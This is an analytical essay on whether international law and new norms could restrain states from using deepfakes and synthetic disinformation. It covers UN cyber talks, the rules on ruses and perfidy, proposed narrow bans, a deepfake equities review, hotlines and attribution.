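Russia brought cyber security to the UN in 1998 and has wanted binding rules ever since. It stressed them again in July 2026, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that takes part in the talks and promotes a UN convention on "international information security". Western governments prefer to apply existing law and the voluntary norms. According to Digital Watch, which follows internet policy, Russia and some allies pressed for binding obligations in the last round of negotiations in July 2025, while the European Union and many others complained that the draft report gave too much weight to proposals without general support.

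Democracies resist a binding rule because they disagree with Russia and China about what needs to be secured. When Western officials talk about cyber security, they usually mean the security of computers and networks. The Russian and Chinese idea of information security also treats the content that travels over the network as a possible threat.

The difference is clearest in the international code of conduct that China, Russia and four Central Asian states proposed in 2015. Governments would promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or to undermine their political, economic and social stability. That promise could cover synthetic disinformation, but it could also cover a truthful report on a president's hidden wealth, which can undermine political stability too. Under another clause, governments would cooperate to curb information that incites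 "terrorism, separatism or extremism", words that Russia and China apply to peaceful opponents. A 2011 version also protected countries' "spiritual and cultural environment".

Western governments feared that such a treaty would give censorship a legal basis and allow autocrats to treat foreign news as aggression. The Soviet Union had already revived the broadcasting convention in 1982 for much the same purpose. The fear also shaped the Human Rights Council's resolutions, in which the Council asks states to refrain from disinformation and warns them not to use the problem as an excuse for censorship.

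Russia also promotes non-interference outside the cyber talks. When UN members met to adopt the Global Digital Compact and the wider pact it belongs to, Russia proposed an amendment stressing that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria sponsored it, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German liberal foundation. The amendment failed by a large margin.

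Western governments have their own interest in keeping the norms voluntary, because binding ones might restrict their intelligence agencies. But they also have a good reason to distrust Russia's version, which would protect governments from information instead of protecting audiences from lies, as a norm against synthetic disinformation would.

### Moscow's offers to Washington

Russia has also offered the United States a mutual promise of non-interference more than once. In July 2017 a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, reportedly proposed one in Washington. In 2019 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, suggested modelling it on the letters the two governments exchanged in 1933, when the United States recognised the Soviet Union and each side promised to stay out of the other's internal affairs. That was a poor model, since in 1935 Washington formally protested that Moscow had broken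 the promise by hosting a congress of the Communist International.

On 25 September 2020, a few weeks before the American presidential election, President Putin publicly proposed that Russia and the United States exchange guarantees not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, including elections, by digital or other means. On 19 October American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over cyberattacks, including one on the 2018 Winter Olympics. John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, called Putin's offer "dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda".

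Washington had reasons to decline besides anger. Russia denied interfering in the 2016 election, so it was offering to stop something it said it had never done. Russia also counts American support for Russian civic groups and election monitors as interference. In 2017 American officials told reporters that accepting would have meant giving up efforts to promote democracy in Russia, which they were not willing to do. Neither side could have checked whether the other was keeping a promise about covert operations.

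In 2015 the United States had itself asked Xi Jinping for a promise that would require little of Americans, and Putin's offer was a similar bargain in Russia's favor. But Obama and Xi named one kind of theft, while Putin's guarantee covered interference in general. If Putin had offered to stop making fake videos of American candidates, Washington would have found it harder to refuse.

### When is a lie an unlawful intervention?

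In peacetime, international law's principle of non-intervention forbids a state from using coercion, directly or through others, in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. The International Court of Justice set out this test in the Nicaragua case in 1986 and treated coercion as the essence of prohibited intervention.

Most synthetic disinformation fails the test because it persuades or confuses people without forcing them to do anything. Someone who watched the Talarico video could still vote for him. One could argue that a person who decides on the basis of a lie has not decided freely. But states have lied about each other for centuries without treating the lies as intervention, and Nasu describes the spread of false information as a commonplace, non-coercive form of interference.

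The threshold for prohibited intervention may be falling. According to Nasu, senior British and American officials have both cited manipulation of an electoral system and its outcome as an example. Changing the vote count clearly qualifies. A fake election official announcing that polling stations had closed early would probably be the next strongest case, since it could keep people from voting. A smear is a weaker one. Nasu thinks it may be plausible to argue that using deepfakes to disrupt another country's politics or economy should count as intervention, and that the most exposed states might support this. But he also cites Michael Schmitt, another scholar of the laws of war, who observes that the more diffuse an operation's effects, the harder it is to call coercive. The victim would also have to prove that a state was responsible, which is especially difficult when the state acts through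 proxies.

The state's purpose matters as well. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia reportedly planned a graphic fake video of a Ukrainian attack. In Nasu's view, the video could have been an unlawful intervention if Russia meant to force Ukraine to change its policy. Its illegality would have been less clear if Russia meant only to win support at home or encourage an insurgency, so the video's legality could depend on a motive that outsiders would have to guess. The invasion would have been illegal in any case, because a state can't acquire a right of self-defence by staging an attack. Nasu compares the plan to the Mukden incident of 1931, when Japanese officers staged an explosion as a pretext for seizing Manchuria.

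A different rule also covers fakes meant to start a war or set ethnic groups against each other. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights requires its members to prohibit by law propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites violence. This duty is binding and applies whether or not the propaganda is coercive. But it is only a duty to pass a law, which does little to restrain a government that makes the propaganda itself, and the United States accepted the treaty only with a reservation to protect free speech.

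### Ruses and perfidy

The law permits more deception in wartime. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war and lists misinformation among them. A ruse misleads the enemy without abusing the protection that the laws of war give to people such as medics, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. In May 2021, during fighting in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly spread false information about a ground advance to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels, where it could attack them. Nasu treats this as a lawful ruse.

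The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means persuading enemies that the law protects them, or that they must protect somebody else, and then betraying that belief. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* uses two hypothetical deepfakes to illustrate the difference between perfidy and a permitted ruse. It would be perfidy for a state to fake a Red Cross representative inviting enemy leaders to peace talks so that it could attack them on the way. Faking an enemy commander's order to retreat from important cities would probably be a permitted ruse, because it misleads soldiers about their orders and not about their legal protection. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, lists bogus orders from an enemy commander as an example of a ruse.

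On this reasoning, the fake Zelensky surrender speech was probably lawful as far as it targeted soldiers. Any soldier who believed it and surrendered would still have been entitled to treatment as a prisoner of war. It would have been different if a fake had shown a Russian general promising Ukrainian troops safe passage, and Russian forces had then shot them as they left, because the soldiers would have died trusting a protection the law recognises.

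So a norm against all synthetic disinformation would require armies to give up something the law now allows, in the situation where they would most want to use it. The ban on gas required the same, but armies have rarely had to give up a form of deception.

The law is weakest where civilians are the audience. Its main protections, such as the bans on targeting civilians and on causing them excessive harm, apply to "attacks", meaning acts of violence, and a video is not usually violent. Völkerrechtsblog's third hypothetical case is a deepfaked conversation in which a president plans an imminent nuclear strike on another country's capital. The state that made the fake spreads it on social media to cause panic in both countries. The article concludes that this would be lawful under current law because injuries are not foreseeable enough, even though the terror could be tremendous.

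That conclusion seems too lenient toward the forger. Crowds fleeing a capital would foreseeably hurt people, and the law forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrify civilians. Nasu, citing other scholars, accepts that a deepfake could break that rule, at least if it led to injury or death. But the state that created this fake only made another government appear to threaten violence, and did not threaten anyone itself. A court or a new agreement would have to settle the point.

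Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Nasu applies this duty to deepfakes, but the duty requires commanders only to consider the likely harm and reduce it where feasible.

The table applies these rules to several fakes that have actually circulated, assuming that a state was responsible, though in some cases nobody has shown this. One is a November 2023 video in which Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, appeared to announce a coup against Zelensky. Nguyen describes it as more sophisticated than the Zelensky video.

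| Fake | Setting | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Zelensky tells Ukrainians to surrender, 2022 | War | Ruse, with a duty of care towards civilians |
| Zaluzhnyi announces a coup, 2023 | War | Ruse, with the same duty |
| Putin announces the evacuation of three regions, 2023 | War | Not an attack, but a possible breach of the duty of care |
| Marco Rubio's cloned voice seeks information from officials | Peace | Spying, which international law does not generally forbid |
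| A former pupil accuses James Talarico, 2026 | Peace | Probably too little coercion for unlawful intervention |

A state can also use fakes to obscure whether a war is under way. Nasu describes how false images could disguise special forces entering a country as local insurgents. The victim might then mistake a foreign invasion for an internal revolt until it was too late to respond well, or use force and risk escalating a conflict it had misread. The law offers little help here, because which rules apply depends on the facts the fake is meant to hide. The Biden administration tried another approach in 2022 by publishing intelligence about Russia's plans before Russia could carry them out. Nasu thinks this arguably worked, because it made a pretext harder to use, but is less sure it would work against fakes that support a hidden operation rather than an open invasion.

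## What kind of rule could hold?

International law lets armies fake an enemy's orders and doesn't prohibit most peacetime smears, so a new rule would have to set its own limits. It could be as broad as a promise never to deceive foreigners or as narrow as a promise not to impersonate the Red Cross. A rule is more likely to hold if breaches are easy to recognize and rivals have their own reasons to want it. Someone also has to be able to prove a breach, and a state that cheats in secret shouldn't gain much.

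### From every lie to one kind of fake

The UN Human Rights Council has already asked states not to spread any disinformation, but it is unclear what that rule covers. RT's coverage of the missing girl in Berlin misled people through selection and framing, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that counts as disinformation. Every government with an army also wants to keep the right to deceive an enemy. If one state broke the rule while others kept it, that state alone would be using covert propaganda and military deception.

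A ban on synthetic disinformation alone would cover more as AI spreads. The Iranian operators who invented Western journalists used ChatGPT mostly to polish prose and draft pitches. Once most office software does the same, "made partly with AI" will describe almost any written lie from a ministry. Labels can fail too. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports that in Sudan, footage openly declared to be AI-generated later circulated as an authentic recording, and national television helped promote it. A state that broke the ban would gain only some speed and scale, because states that kept it could still hire actors and forge letters.

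A ban on using AI to impersonate real people in foreign elections would draw a much clearer line, since the person either said the words or didn't and is usually available to ask. It would cover the videos of James Talarico's former pupil and Sherrod Brown's former intern. It would probably also cover Storm-1516's dubbed local news broadcasts, which put words into a newsreader's mouth, but not an invented whistleblower. The drafters would have to set the period it covers, perhaps the six months before a vote. The rule would not cover domestic fakes, such as the January 2024 robocall in which an American political consultant used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire residents not to vote in the primary.

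Governments that face competitive elections want this rule more than governments that don't. Still, Russia has offered the United States a mutual promise of non-interference, and a proposal limited to fake recordings would test whether that offer was sincere.

A ban on faking orders and statements by leaders and commanders in a crisis would cover two very different situations. On the battlefield, a fake order is a lawful ruse that can win or save a town, and it is especially useful to the weaker side. In their 2023 brief, Byman and colleagues imagine a deepfake of a Russian general ordering troops to withdraw from a besieged Ukrainian city so that relief can get in. Few people would approve of a rule that forbade Ukraine to do this.

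The case for a rule is much stronger if it covers only fakes about nuclear use. States would promise not to fabricate a nuclear order, threat or warning from any country's leader or military command. Every nuclear-armed government would be in danger if a rival believed such a fake. A reckless government might still expect to gain from nuclear disinformation, as Moscow apparently did when it spread the "dirty bomb" story in 2022. But that story was mainly an accusation, and the rule would cover only fabricated recordings of leaders or commanders.

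Rivals have agreed on a commitment almost this narrow, though governments seem more willing to sign a one-sentence commitment than to explain it. In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls this an encouraging precedent but notes that the statement did not define how the commitment should work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that there are still no agreed definitions or ways of holding anyone to account.

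The narrowest candidate would forbid faking messages from medical and relief organisations. The laws of war already forbid some of these fakes as perfidy, but only when they lead to an enemy's death, injury or capture. The new rule would also cover cases that probably fall outside that ban, such as a cloned voice of a hospital director that only frightens civilians out of a town, and it would apply in peace as well as war.

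Almost every government has to worry about wounded soldiers and epidemics. The 2023 brief suggests that even states already using deepfakes may want limits on those that could disrupt health care. Kempkey and colleagues cite a finding that 75 per cent of UN peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety, and aid workers in the same places presumably face similar risks. A government that broke such limits would usually gain little, although it may sometimes decide that a target is worth the damage, as the United States reportedly did when it used a vaccination programme in the hunt for Osama bin Laden.

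| Rule | Clarity | Shared interest | Provability | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state disinformation | Poor, because spin and half-truths blur the line | Weak, since armies want to keep their ruses | Falsity is often provable, intent and orders seldom | A great deal |
| No synthetic disinformation | Fair, but worse as AI enters ordinary software | Mixed | An accuser must also show that AI was involved | Some speed and scale |
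| No AI impersonation in foreign elections | Good, with fixed dates | Strong among democracies, doubtful elsewhere | Falsity within hours, the sponsor perhaps after the vote | Uncertain, and most in the last days |
| No faked orders on the battlefield | Good | Weak | The victim knows, but may keep quiet | Possibly a battle |
| No faked nuclear orders or threats | Good | Strong among nuclear-armed states | Falsity within minutes if a direct line works, the sponsor harder | Usually little, at enormous risk |
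| No faked medical or relief messages | Very good | Strong almost everywhere | The organisation can deny it at once, the sponsor is harder | Usually little |

The rules that do best in the table would have stopped the least of what states now do. A relief rule would not have covered the Talarico video, Radio Lengo Songo or the fake journalists. The relief and nuclear rules are still worth trying first, because rivals might keep them. The election rule is harder to agree on but worth more bargaining, because it covers something Russia is already doing.

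### The code of conduct on offer

In their 2023 brief, Byman and colleagues propose an international agreement or code of conduct on governments' use of deepfakes, perhaps under the United Nations. The proposal is only a sketch and does not list forbidden acts. They offer as a precedent, though a flawed one, the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has protocols for exchanging information in criminal investigations. The Convention helps police pursue criminals across borders but does little to restrain a government's own agencies, so it is a better model for sharing evidence than for a promise not to deceive.

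A code could be presented at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, told the meeting that generative AI was undermining the credibility of evidence. But a small group of willing governments would probably have to write the code elsewhere, as the opponents of land mines did with their treaty.

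### How a deepfake review would run

The brief's other proposal, for the US government alone, is a "Deepfakes Equities Process" in which agencies with different interests ("equities") would decide together whether to use a fake. It is modeled on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which deals with software flaws unknown to their maker. An agency that finds such a flaw can keep it secret for hacking or report it so that the maker can fix it.

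*The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how the U.S. government would handle an imaginary flaw in Microsoft Word discovered by the FBI. The FBI reports it to a secretariat, usually run by the National Security Agency. The secretariat tells ten agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how they would be affected, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Hackers at the NSA might want to use the flaw against an Iranian drone factory. Others might worry that Iran would notice and use the same flaw against the Pentagon, which also uses Word. If the agencies can't agree, they vote, and those that lose can appeal to the National Security Council.

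Under a proposal by Byman and colleagues in a 2024 paper, an agency that wants to use a deepfake would submit a description of it and its likely effects to a White House commission. A senior director of the National Security Council would chair the commission. The departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and the director of national intelligence would each send a member, and someone from civil society with a security clearance would represent the public.

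The commission would consider whether the fake is likely to work, who will see it and which innocent people it might harm. It would also consider whether the fake is legal, whom it portrays, what it is for and how likely it is to be traced back to the government. The presumption would be against approval, and the president would make the final decision. The paper allows for delegating that power during a war, and perhaps for approving some categories in advance if deepfakes become common.

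The 2023 article describes a hypothetical case in which the American military wants to release a fake of Vladimir Putin before the 2022 invasion, bragging that he could make Russians believe Nazis ran Ukraine. Some agencies object that the fake would have more impact once the war had begun. Others fear that it would later discredit genuine footage of Russian atrocities, or doubt that it would change Russian opinion at all.

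Two commercial scenarios in the 2024 paper show how the questions can lead to different judgments. In the first, a drug company stores fake designs among its real ones so that a foreign thief wastes a large sum on a medicine that doesn't work. Only a thief would see the fakes, and all but one of the six experts interviewed were enthusiastic. The paper also describes a thief who builds a missile from a fake design and loses six employees when it explodes. All but one of the experts accepted that the thief was responsible. In the second commercial scenario, a government uses a deepfake to calm a stock market after hackers have caused a panic. All six experts opposed this because the government would be lying to the public on behalf of a private company.

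### Does a review license what it regulates?

A board that can approve deepfakes will sooner or later approve some, and foreign governments that read its published procedures would learn that the United States means to keep the option. The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted a simpler policy. *U.S. Government Should Reject Deepfakes in Foreign Affairs* describes the group's letter urging the Pentagon and the State Department to give up deepfakes for foreign influence operations and lead a global effort against them. The 2024 paper acknowledges the appeal of never using deepfakes, but argues that governments will be drawn to them anyway, sometimes for the best of reasons, so officials need rules for when that happens.

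The history of the VEP supports the critics. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. For the first three years agencies did not follow it. A former White House adviser told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it did so internally. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt, as are some that foreign governments share. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that the board had previously chosen to keep, but it did not report how many it was still keeping. Most of the process is policy rather than law, so a president can change it without Congress.

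A deepfake review could easily end up with similar gaps, such as not covering clips made by a contractor or an ally. One of the experts in the 2024 paper, a former White House lawyer, said that if the president had already approved a covert action, the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes in it.

The comparison also fails because other countries can't tell whether a deepfake board has refused a request or secretly approved it. When the VEP decides to disclose a flaw, a company receives a report and can fix its product, but a refusal by the board has no visible result.

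A review is still better than leaving the choice to an officer with 48 hours to finish a mission, and it might keep a democracy from making some bad mistakes. But to support a norm, it would need a public list of fakes it could never approve, starting with fakes of relief organisations and nuclear orders. The six experts already agreed on one entry, deepfakes aimed at a government's own population. A yearly count of approvals would also help, even if it were usually zero.

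### Going first

A few states can start a norm without a treaty, as opponents of anti-satellite weapons have shown. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the ground, sea or air. Such tests leave debris in orbit. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* counts 37 other countries that have made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution encouraging it, according to SpaceNews (2023).

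But China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained, so of the four countries that have shown they can destroy a satellite, only the United States supported it. The Americans also gave up little by making the promise, since the Pentagon depends on satellites and strongly supported the idea. Breaches are also easy to see, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department calling the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The article counts 16 destructive tests since 1968, which left more than 6,300 pieces of debris.

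Radar can't detect a cloned voice, so the first state to renounce deepfakes would need another way to make its promise credible. It could write the ban into domestic law and have its legislature's intelligence committee certify every year that the agencies had complied. Foreigners would still have to trust the committee, but a breach would be a crime at home, and officials who discovered one would have a legal reason to report it. A country with a free press can make such a promise more believable than a closed country can.

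### Proof and penalties

Governments would also need to agree in advance on what an accuser has to show. The nearest thing to a common standard comes from the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, a group linked to the UN and led by international standards bodies. Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat* reports that the group published two papers in July 2025. BetaNews' *International collaboration aims to combat deepfakes and AI misuse* says one of them surveys existing standards for media authenticity. Such standards can help an accuser show that somebody altered a video, but not who paid for it.

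A standard for state responsibility would need levels of confidence, like those in intelligence reports, and a threshold for how involved the state must be. The "effective control" test from the Nicaragua case is too strict here. A more workable threshold would hold a state responsible if it knowingly funded or coordinated a group that made synthetic disinformation. It would not cover groups whose fakes a government merely tolerates.

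Someone then has to apply the standard. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. It would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports, which regulators could use as an impartial basis for sanctions. Journalists and whistleblowers would add to the technical evidence. No single government would control the network, and it would leave penalties to others.

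The closest working body is the chemical weapons inspectorate's team for identifying attackers, but it needed a mandate from member states, which covers only Syria, and its findings can take years. An observatory could start without a vote, but it would have no right to demand records, and AI companies, banks and spy agencies hold the best evidence. It would need agreements with the companies before the next election, since negotiating for logs after a fake appears would take too long. Russia would call it biased whatever it did, but everyone else would find its reports more persuasive if they included cases against the governments that funded it.

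Penalties have a poor record. Britain sanctioned the think tank behind Storm-1516 in December 2025, and ten months later the network was smearing Senate candidates. One government's sanctions do little to people who keep their money in their own country. A group of states could agree beforehand on joint measures, such as expelling diplomats and barring the contractors involved from all their markets, so they wouldn't have to negotiate after each incident. The penalties should be temporary, so that a false alarm doesn't permanently end the agreement.

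### Quick denials

When a fake concerns nuclear weapons, a denial within minutes is more useful than identifying the source years later. Hotlines between governments are a working precedent. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends using such channels regularly, as the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres have done with daily exchanges, so that they are familiar in a crisis. The European Leadership Network wants governments to test existing lines, open new ones where none exist and include AI-related incidents in their procedures. Governments can take these steps without waiting for a treaty.

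A hotline is no use if the other side doesn't answer or nobody believes the messages sent over it. China did not respond after the United States found its surveillance balloon in 2023. In Syria, American and Russian forces had a line to keep them from attacking each other by accident, but over time Russia used it to make vague threats. Russia then warned the Americans to leave a position that it was about to attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but the Russians misread this and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

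The voice on the line could also be cloned. The institute suggests checking callers with fingerprints, iris scans or voiceprints, and agreeing on coded messages with fixed meanings, such as "No launch detected". It rates voiceprints as easy for different countries to adopt but easy to misuse, which makes them a poor defence against voice cloning. Iris scans are safer, though rivals may not want to give each other their leaders' biometric data. Fixed codes are probably the most practical option because neither side has to share personal data.

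### Cutting off state users

AI companies can act faster than any of these bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic already close accounts that they connect to covert state operations, without needing any government to agree first. But operators can still switch to a laxer company or a private model. Many more companies signed the 2024 Munich accord, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft (Global Government Forum, *Tech firms sign pact to counter AI deepfakes as elections near*, 2024), but it did not require them to stop serving governments that made deceptive content.

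Companies might also be slower to cut off their own government. None of the state operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in the autumn of 2026 was run on behalf of the United States. There may have been no American operations to find, but foreign governments will want to know whether the same rule would apply to the Pentagon. The companies could publish a policy with no exceptions and let the outside body check how they apply it.

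### Closed states could sign and cheat

The most serious argument against any ban is that open societies would keep it and closed ones wouldn't. A democracy that broke the ban would risk leaks, lawsuits and hostile press coverage. Russia could sign, keep using synthetic disinformation through contractors and accuse others of violations, much as the Soviet Union used the broadcasting convention.

The strength of this objection depends on what the honest side gives up. Russia already makes fakes of American candidates, so its signature on an election rule would not leave the United States more exposed. American agencies would lose the right to make such fakes, but Byman and colleagues advise them not to anyway. If Russia cheated, the United States could at least accuse it of breaking a specific promise. The objection is much stronger against a ban on battlefield ruses, because Ukraine might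 give up something that saves lives. It is also right about complacency, because a government would be worse off than before if it stopped looking for fakes once a rival had signed. The United States has already cut its monitoring without any such agreement.

### A ban could invite censorship

Governments that fear foreign news would like a rule against "false information" and would read it broadly. A safer rule would be a promise by states not to make certain fakes, themselves or through proxies. It needn't require anyone to block a broadcast or delete a post. The 1936 convention made governments police private stations, which is a good reason not to copy it. A narrow rule about fabricated recordings also wouldn't cover an accurate article on a president's hidden wealth.

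A government could still abuse the rule by calling an exiled newspaper a foreign proxy, or by calling a genuine leaked recording a fake and demanding penalties for it. A former intern with nothing to hide is the best witness to whether a recording of them is real, but a minister caught taking a bribe is a poor one. The accuser should therefore have to prove to an outside body that a recording is fake, with evidence beyond a denial.

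### Older lies would go untouched

Most of the disinformation in Sudan's war was text or real material taken out of context, and *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* found AI only in some instances. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of regulation around the world, points out that people were faking images and impersonating others long before AI, and that AI mainly makes this easier to do at scale. A ban on AI fakes might even make the older methods seem acceptable, as the stigma on nuclear weapons did for heavy conventional bombing.

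A norm against synthetic disinformation can be useful without covering every kind of deception, just as the ban on gas was useful without covering explosive shells. But the rule should not be limited to AI, because a forger could then evade it by hiring a lookalike. Germany used a similar loophole in 1915, when it released chlorine from cylinders and argued that the Hague ban covered only projectiles. The rule should forbid fabricating a real person's words or a relief organisation's message by any method. Investigators would then not have to prove that AI was used.

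Denmark has moved part of the way in its domestic law. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reports that the Danish government proposed copyright amendments in 2025 to protect people's appearance and voice against realistic digital imitations. This approach treats taking somebody's face or voice as the wrong. The proposal covers only digital imitations, so it would not stop a lookalike. Neither it nor a broader international rule would stop a television channel from showing real pictures of one war and saying they came from another.
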